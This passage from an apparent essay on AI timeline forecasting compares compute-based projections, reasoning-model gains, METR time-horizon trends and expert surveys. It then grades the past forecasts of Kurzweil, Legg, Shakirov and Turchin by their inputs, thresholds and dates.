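| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 2031 | 2038 | 2051 |
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023) | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 |
| 3 times | 2029 | 2031 | 2037 |
| 6 times | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 |
| 10 times | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 |

Threefold growth brings the middle threshold forward by fifteen years. It also makes the choice of threshold matter less, since the lowest and highest thresholds are then reached eight years apart instead of 34. Cotra chose a low rate partly because she suspected that published measurements overstated progress by tracking the tests researchers were trying to beat. That was a reasonable worry, but nearly all later estimates are higher than hers.

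### Reasoning before answering

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and post-training shapes how it uses what it has learned. Until 2024, post-training typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before replying. OpenAI trained it to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

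The reasoning also uses more inference compute, the compute used each time the model runs. Each token takes about the same amount of compute to produce, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses about 50 times as much as one that answers at once. A developer can therefore get better answers from a smaller model by using more compute each time it runs. The threshold for human-level AI then depends on both training and inference compute, and a forecast that counts only the training run leaves out this tradeoff. Cheaper chips do lower the cost of both training and inference.

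Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods could replace about 90% of pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training. The ratio is rough and varies by test.

These savings probably explain how OpenAI could release GPT-5, in August 2025, with less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February. Until then, each whole-numbered version of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the practice problems and the compute for experiments to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. So it applied them to a smaller model, which beat the larger one at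 useful work such as coding. Anyone who forecast ability from training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

GPT-5 does not show that larger training runs had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate what ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute should achieve, and finds that GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or slightly better. On the capability scale, with k at 0.168, ten times the compute should add 0.39, and GPT-4.5 exceeded that by scoring 0.49 more than GPT-4. The disappointment with GPT-4.5 was commercial. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

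The reasoning model o3 is a more striking exception. It scored 2.51, a gain of 0.91 over GPT-4, with less than three times GPT-4's training compute. By the same formula, the extra compute accounts for at most 0.18 of that gain, or about a fifth. To reach o3's score by increasing compute alone, OpenAI would have needed about 225 times GPT-4's compute, or 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than the trend implies for the largest training runs of 2026.

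This kind of saving may be hard to repeat. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling up reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and any further scaling would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without publishing its training compute, so outsiders can't check that prediction.

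The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is the smaller model.

### Comparing measured capability with chip prices

If cheaper computing set the pace of AI, capability should improve faster when the price of computing falls faster. Two measures of capability allow a rough check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that leading models improved by 0.35 a year on its capability scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. The evidence for this acceleration is moderate, because the method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

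The other measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR gave software tasks to skilled people, paid them extra for speed or success, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. It gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had doubled about every seven months.

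*METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but a later correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Other estimates of the doubling time are now around four months.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any job for eight hours. The tasks are mostly programming, with clear instructions and results that can be scored, and a 50% success rate is too low for most employers. METR also warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours with its current tasks. If a model passes nearly all of them, its horizon is longer than the longest task, and the exact figure depends on a handful of tasks and the shape of the fitted curve. METR tested Claude Mythos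 Preview in early 2026 and gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for its horizon.

Newer measurements are therefore patchy. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the index has kept up its faster pace without clearly speeding up again. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which models must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that time horizons on this kind of test could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes. Astra was close to the limit of this test too, but longer written reasoning cannot explain the gain.

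Chip price-performance was nearly flat from early 2023 until buyers began moving to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in mid-2024. Capability began improving faster around April 2024, before those chips were in use, so cheaper hardware can't have started the acceleration. Reasoning training better explains most of it, since every model that set a new record on the capability scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

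This is good evidence against predicting next year's AI from this year's chip prices, but weak evidence about longer periods. It covers only one plateau of about eighteen months, when rising budgets kept training compute growing. The two capability measures also track each other closely and depend on many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Over a decade, chip prices matter a great deal. If price-performance had stayed at its 2012 level instead of doubling every two years, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have bought about a forty-fifth as much compute.

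### What current forecasters use

Some forecasters now start from measured capability rather than hardware. The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

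Most of the reasons for the change were about time horizons. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 more doublings, or 3.4 years at the old rate and 2.5 years at the new one. Requiring one year of work instead of three saves another 1.6 doublings, about six months. (A horizon at 80% success is shorter than one at 50%, so the real wait at a constant rate would be longer. The group's model also lets AI speed up its own development.)

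Commercial results also served as evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added revenue to their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, along with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They track how long it takes uplift minus one to double. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, so they work three times as fast.

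A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* argues that a solid uplift trend would be much better evidence than time horizons. That seems right, because uplift measures real work, including the untidy parts that METR's tasks leave out. But nobody has a long series of reliable uplift measurements yet, and revenue is an imperfect substitute because it also depends on prices and fashion.

This kind of forecast still relies on compute. The group uses horizons, uplift and revenue to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, then projects when developers will have it. The calculation has the same form as Cotra's, except that the threshold comes from measured trends rather than the brain.

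The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an 80% median chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so a median that didn't assume arrival by 2100 would be later.

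Different definitions account for some of the gap between 2028 and 2050, but they can't account for two decades. The panel's AGI must do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder only has to replace programmers at AI companies. But Kokotajlo also forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and he moved that date about a year and a half earlier too.

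A larger part comes from differing expectations about whether skill at programming will carry over to other work. People who expect it to carry over to law or management can treat METR's trend as a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, while people who think each occupation has its own untested difficulties can accept the whole trend and still expect decades of work. Hardly anyone has measured time horizons for work without a clear right answer, so we can't yet tell which view is correct. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress, which is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though not necessarily by twenty years.

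Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will accelerate its own development. According to Epoch AI, this depends on the returns to research. If doubling total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the methods, AI systems that do AI research can make progress faster and faster, but if it less than doubles efficiency, the acceleration fades. Estimates of this return are very uncertain and fall both above and below that threshold. Forecasters who expect progress to keep accelerating can predict human-level AI soon after the automated coder, while those who expect the acceleration to fade must allow more time for ordinary progress.

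### If methods depend on compute

The strongest defence of forecasts from hardware is that compute produces much of the algorithmic progress that seems to reduce the need for it. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Small tests are often misleading. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Others work only at large scale. For example, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

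Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Their experiments support this for the change from LSTMs to transformers, but they include no innovations after 2023 and leave out reasoning training, which brought large gains while the training compute of the best models barely grew. Improving data may also take less compute than improving network designs. Methods plausibly depend heavily on compute, but the evidence is too limited to say how heavily.

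The difference matters most after spending levels off. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year while compute grows fivefold, and human-level AI needs 10³⁷ FLOP with the methods of 2025. If efficiency keeps growing threefold a year after 2030, the date is 2037. If its growth slows in proportion to the growth of compute, it falls to about 1.3-fold a year from mid-2030 and the date is 2045. For a threshold of 10³¹ FLOP, the date is 2029 in both cases, because effective compute reaches that level before spending levels off.

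## Scoring past forecasts built on hardware and data

Several forecasts of human-level AI based on hardware and data are old enough to compare with what happened. Grading three parts of each forecast separately is better than checking only whether AI arrived on the predicted date, because a forecaster can be right about computing and wrong about what it would achieve, or get the date right through errors that cancel out.

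The input is the predicted amount of computing, data or money. A grader can divide the predicted amount by the actual one and count the doublings between them. If someone predicted 1,000 and the true figure was 125, the forecast was three doublings too high. The threshold is the amount the forecaster considered enough for human-level AI, and nobody can test it until someone has passed it. The date needs a definition of human-level AI and, ideally, a probability, which a grader can mark with the Brier score:

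score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the deadline has not passed, the forecast is still open. The grader should work from what the forecaster wrote at the time, because people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

### Four forecasts

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that computer speed per unit cost "is now doubling every year". *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and predicts that $1,000 will buy that much computing power "around the year 2023". According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book also claims that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries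 to tell a machine from a person through written conversations with both.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with an expected value of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Two years later he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution with the same mean and mode. Legg told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he had formed the view around 2001, after reading an earlier book by Kurzweil. He reasoned that if computing and data both grew exponentially, methods that could use more of both would become more valuable, so researchers would look for them and probably find them.

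In *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, Shakirov (2016) argued that "superhuman level AI is reasonably possible even within next 5 to 10 years". He extended trends in test scores and considered what a large budget would buy.

In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, written at the end of 2018, Turchin looked for the year when the chance of dangerous AI would reach 5%. He wrote that for analysing risk "we need not a median time, but the earliest time of AI creation". He defined dangerous AI as AI able to cause a global catastrophe, which might not require fully human-level ability.

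### The price and quantity of computing

Kurzweil's appendix gives a formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The published formula predicts 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per $1,000 for 2023. A $270 AMD graphics card that one of the forecaster's defenders cited that year as very good value provides 7.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. If the $1,000 is in 2005 money, the card provides about 1.2 × 10¹⁴, so the prediction was about 85 times too high, or 6.4 doublings. The formula gives a far higher value than the curve this defender had drawn. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ FLOP/s sometime between 2034 and 2039.

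The book gives inconsistent dates for when $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations a second. The date is the early 2030s in a passage that AI Impacts cites, but late 2025 according to the formula. Even the later date looks too early, since a two-year doubling time gives about 2042.

Kurzweil did better on Moore's law, which he expected to end "no later than the year 2019". After 2020, transistor density on Nvidia's leading chips rose much more slowly than the law requires. He also expected a new kind of hardware to take over and keep growth accelerating, but growth was slower than he predicted.

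Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers on LINPACK, a standard test in which a computer solves a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. He predicted about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. The fastest machine in late 2020, Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. His prediction was a little more than twice Fugaku's speed, which is a good result for a forecast made eleven years ahead.

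Legg also thought machines were heading for 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030, which he called "just plain nuts". The LINPACK record was still below 2 × 10¹⁸ in late 2025, so it would have to double almost six times in four years to get there. But the Colossus 2 data centre had already reached a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 16-bit arithmetic in 2026. Legg was probably too optimistic about the machines on his graph, but too cautious about those that now train AI because he did not foresee how much companies would spend on them.

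Turchin inferred a fourfold gain in cost-effectiveness in a single year from two Nvidia systems. The DGX-1 of 2017 cost $149,000, and the DGX-2 of 2018 cost $400,000 and, by Nvidia's account, trained networks ten times as fast. Dividing 10 by the price ratio of 2.7 gives 3.7, which he rounded to 4. Both systems used the same chip, the V100, with eight in the DGX-1 and sixteen in the DGX-2. Peak speed therefore doubled while the price rose 2.7-fold, so FLOP/s per dollar fell by about a quarter. Any gain in training speed beyond that doubling had to come from memory, software and the connections between chips.

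A customer whose programs ran ten times faster did get more for their money, but no one could project that speedup forward as a yearly rate. If cost-effectiveness grew fourfold every year, it would multiply by 65,000 in eight years. Nvidia's leading chips improved 37-fold in the nine years from 2016 to 2025.

Turchin also credited a chip from the start-up Graphcore with about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. According to the article he quotes, the chip has 1,216 cores with 10¹¹ FLOP/s each, for a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 800 times less than his figure.

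### Data, network size and test scores

Turchin's "human dataset" is everything a child experiences, which he estimated at about 100,000 hours of video, or nearly twelve years of continuous footage. At 30 frames a second, this is about 10 billion images. The largest image collection he considered had 375 million, and such collections had been doubling about every eight months. At that rate, five more doublings would take 3.3 years and bring the total to 12 billion, so he expected developers to match the human dataset in 2021 or 2022.

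The arithmetic is correct, but the date depends on the starting point. Turchin also mentions a Google video collection of only about 40 hours. Reaching 100,000 hours from there takes 11.3 doublings, which gives 2025 at the same rate. He found the size of the human dataset "surprisingly similar" to 100 billion images, the number at which image recognition would become almost perfect if the trend continued. But 100 billion is ten times the size of the human dataset, and reaching it would take another two years.

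His prediction still came true. In 2019, researchers released HowTo100M, a collection of about 134,000 hours of instructional video. In 2022, Google trained models on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images.

Legg told Patel that he had expected developers in the 2020s to start training on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He was right about this too. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times a rough estimate of what a person sees and hears in twenty years. But his 2009 post discusses supercomputers, algorithms and how the brain learns, and does not mention the growth of training data. This prediction deserves less credit than one he wrote down, because it is known only from an interview more than a decade later.

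Turchin's forecast of network size was much too high. He compared a Google network from 2012 with one billion parameters to one from 2016 with 130 billion, and treated this as hundredfold growth in five years, or 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, networks would reach 100 trillion parameters around 2024, roughly matching his low estimate of the number of synapses in a brain. Meta's largest Llama model that year had 405 billion parameters, about 1/250 of that number. The largest mixture-of-experts models with published sizes had one or two trillion.

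The 2016 network was a mixture of experts that used only a small part of its parameters at a time, so it was a poor match for the 2012 network. Training compute was also an obstacle. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, an ordinary network with 100 trillion parameters needs 2 quadrillion tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Shakirov relied more on test scores. The best top-5 error on ImageNet had fallen from 25.8% in 2011 to 3.6% in 2015, and he expected it to fall below 2% soon. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, found that it had reached 1.2% by 2020. He concluded that the trend had generally continued, but his figures show it slowing. The error halved about every 1.4 years from 2011 to 2015 and about every 3.2 years from 2015 to 2020.

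When Shakirov made his forecast, a network could predict Wikipedia articles with a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 27 per word. He thought larger networks would bring this well below 10, and that chatbots might write reasonable stories and answer with common sense before the end of 2016. Chinchilla's loss in 2022 corresponds to roughly 14 per word, though on different text. By then, language models could hold a sensible conversation. Shakirov was right that better text prediction would lead to this, but he expected it about six years too early.

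Other scores are harder to interpret. Shakirov cites a conversion of network scores on questions about pictures into the equivalent age of a child. That age rose from 4.45 years in May 2015 to 6.2 in March 2016, and at that pace it would have reached 18 in late 2021. In translation, he found that a network outscored human translators 40 to 36 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Turchin put the professional human level at 50 and expected machines to reach it in 2023. They used different collections of text, so a BLEU score of 40 could count as above or below human level.

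### The thresholds

Turchin's hardware threshold of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s was less cautious than he intended. He argued that using the lowest tenth of the published estimates of the brain's computation was safer than using the median. But the estimates he cited run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, and he gave their median as 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. His threshold is at the bottom of that median range, and his own rule would have given a lower threshold.

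As Turchin said, AI hardware had already passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2018. Five DGX-2 systems reached that speed for $2 million. Human-level AI did not follow, and one reason is that his threshold covers the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. At 40% of their peak speed, the five machines would have needed 2.4 years to train GPT-3 and about 160 years to train GPT-4. Turchin noted that a model of the human mind would need "extensive education", but he did not include the computation for that education in the threshold.

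Kurzweil used the same figure for the brain but did not claim that hardware alone was enough. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that whether the software will exist is more controversial. His appendix gives a higher threshold of 10¹⁹ for simulating the brain's connections in detail. On his price curve, this thousandfold difference delays the date by only eight and a half years. With a two-year doubling time, the delay is twenty years, so his overestimate of growth also made the choice of threshold look less important than it was.

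Shakirov based his hardware argument on a billion-dollar budget. He calculated that half would buy 64,000 graphics cards, each capable of about 7 trillion FLOP/s, and the other half would pay for 2,000 researchers. Running at 40% of their combined peak speed of 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cards could have completed 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half months. That is about five times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a twelfth of that used to train GPT-4.

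He called such an investment "very reasonable to expect", and he was right. In 2024, the leading training clusters cost about nine times as much as the graphics cards he described, and in 2026 about fifty times as much. These investments produced very useful AI, but his budget was clearly not enough for superhuman AI with the methods of the time.

Shakirov also argued from the anatomy of the brain. He estimated that neural networks already performed at about human level on the tasks handled by 70% of the cortex, such as vision and speech, and saw no reason why the other 30% should be much harder. Networks had gone from AlexNet to human-level image recognition in about three years, so he expected human-level reasoning less than three years after a 2015 neural chatbot. That implies a date of 2018 at the latest, which was clearly wrong. The areas responsible for complex reasoning may look like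 the rest of the cortex under a microscope, but that similarity doesn't show how hard it is to train a machine to do their work.

The data thresholds fared no better. Shakirov calculated that four graphics cards could process two years of a toddler's waking video in ten hours. That figure is for a trained network that only recognises what is in each frame. Learning from the video would take about 28 hours by the same benchmark, which is still short. But the number of frames doesn't measure what a child does with them, and nobody has produced a four-year-old's common sense in this way. Turchin's human dataset did not bring human-level performance either.

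### The dates

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029 is still open. Whether a machine passes depends heavily on the rules, since a few minutes of chat with an untrained judge is much easier than hours of questioning by an expert. Anyone who wants to score the forecast fairly should choose the rules before looking at the results.

Legg's forecast is also open, but we can use its log-normal distribution to calculate how much of it time has already ruled out. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with variance σ², and the mean divided by the mode equals e^(3σ²/2). Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's mean was 16 years away and his mode 13, so σ² is 0.138 and the median falls in December 2026. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of that year, about half of the original probability will have been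 ruled out, and updating on that alone would move the median to early 2031.

Legg has not moved his date for AGI. In an interview that Frontier Voices' *shane legg* dates to December 2025, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. His 2011 distribution, updated only for the absence of AGI by the end of 2025, would give about 36% by the end of 2028. So he became more optimistic by keeping the same date, unless his definition had become easier to meet. Frontier Voices presents the forecast as unchanged since 2009, but the post from that year does not use the term "minimal AGI".

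His definition is now unusually easy to test, though someone would have to run the test. According to The Decoder, a system qualifies if it passes tests of all the usual human cognitive tasks and teams with full access cannot find a weak point after months of searching.

Legg told Patel that in 2029 someone would say he had been wrong, even though he had only claimed a 50% chance. His complaint is fair, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so it can be judged only against other forecasts. A 5% forecast will score 0.0025 if AGI does not arrive by the deadline and 0.90 if it does.

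Shakirov quotes a second forecast, with a shorter deadline, that Legg made in 2011. Legg expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato was a single network that could chat, describe images, play video games and control a robot arm. It came fairly close to what Legg described, but it appeared in 2022, more than two years late.

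Shakirov called generally superhuman AI "reasonably possible" within five to ten years, a period that ends in 2026. Hardly anyone claims that AI has reached that level, but the forecast is too vague to score, since something can be reasonably possible and still not happen. He made a more precise forecast in 2017, which Turchin reports as a 70% chance before 2027. If it fails, its Brier score will be 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower is better).

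Turchin derived a 5% chance of human-level AI by 2021 from an expert survey whose early probabilities rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2017. He derived a date of 2022 from neural-network performance. In 2021 he admitted that some of these early predictions had become "clearly not true", but this was too harsh, because an event with a 5% chance should fail to happen 19 times out of 20. When it doesn't happen, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025. A grader would need dozens of such forecasts to know whether his probabilities were sensible.

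He was less cautious elsewhere in the same paper, writing that various measures of neural networks put the median date for near-human AI within the coming decade. That claim is open until the end of 2028. His revised forecast in 2021 gave a 10% chance of dangerous AI before 2030. He says the record is hard to follow because reviewers asked him to remove specific dates from the journal version of his first paper, in case they encouraged states to pursue AI.

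| Forecaster | Input | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Price of computing in 2023: about 85 times too optimistic | 10¹⁶ calculations a second: passed, not enough alone | 2029: open |
| Legg | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020: two years late | More data than a lifetime: passed, but too vague to grade | Mean of 2028: open |
| Shakirov | Half a billion dollars of GPUs: correct, later far exceeded | The same GPUs: passed, not enough | 2021–2026: almost certainly missed |
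| Turchin | Human dataset: correct; fourfold yearly gain and 100 trillion parameters: wrong | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and the human dataset: passed, not enough | 5% by 2021 or 2022: one case cannot settle it |

Turchin also quotes a blogger who used hardware alone and expected the yearly chance of human-level AI to peak in the mid to late 2030s. The blogger added that his approach would prove mistaken if such AI had not arrived by 2100. Stating in advance what would count as failure is good practice, but a deadline that far away is of little use for scoring the method now.

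### Slow chips and late AI

Slow progress in chip prices does not mean that human-level AI must be far off. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported that computing now seemed to take about twelve years to get ten times cheaper. She called the result tentative and did not use it to forecast a date for AI.

At the end of 2017, the largest known training run was AlphaGo Zero's, at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4's run, in 2025, used about 3,300 times as much. A forecaster in 2017 who assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every twelve years, and that developers would never spend more on a run, would have predicted that a run the size of Grok 4's would become affordable around 2060.

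Turchin argued that the computing available for AI would grow much faster than FLOP per dollar because budgets were rising and researchers were moving to specialised chips. He expected the growth rate that OpenAI had measured, about tenfold a year, to last at least another five years. That was much too optimistic, but it was far closer than forecasts based only on prices. He was wrong to treat the extra computing as a sign that human-level AI was near, because nobody knew how much computing that would take.

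Even if spending levels off and growth in compute depends on chip prices, a forecaster who predicts late AI because chip price-performance is improving slowly still has to show that human-level AI requires a lot of compute.

### Right dates and wrong reasons

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, the correct date would be only weak evidence that his method of extrapolating computer prices worked. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing by 2023, and that is likely to take until the 2030s. If a company builds such a system on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, two of his errors will have cancelled out, because he overestimated how fast computing would get cheaper and failed to foresee how much companies would spend on it. The date would still be good evidence that he sensed the general direction early.

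Luck also matters because there are so many forecasts. If forty people name dates spread evenly over forty years, about five of them will be within two years of the right answer, whichever year it turns out to be. A guess therefore has about a 12% chance of success. If a sound method has a 50% chance of coming that close, a success multiplies the odds that the forecaster's method is sound by about four. Someone who had given the method a 10% chance of being sound should then raise that to about 31%. That is still too high if the forecaster's inputs have already turned out wrong.

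The four forecasts are also far from independent. Legg got his central idea from Kurzweil. Shakirov cites Legg's prediction in support of his own, and Turchin cites both Kurzweil and Shakirov. Shakirov and Turchin also thank each other in their acknowledgements. This is normal among people interested in the same question, but it means that agreement between the forecasts adds little evidence for any of them.

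In the comments on Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident in a window of only eighteen years when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing gave roughly similar estimates, but he acknowledged that this was probably a biased sample.

Moravec's failed forecast of 2010 and Cotra's original median of about 2050 are two more cases, but they are also based on the computing power of the brain. All these forecasts are about the same event, so if human-level AI arrives in 2028, Kurzweil and Legg will both look right, but that would count as little more than one success for the method they share.
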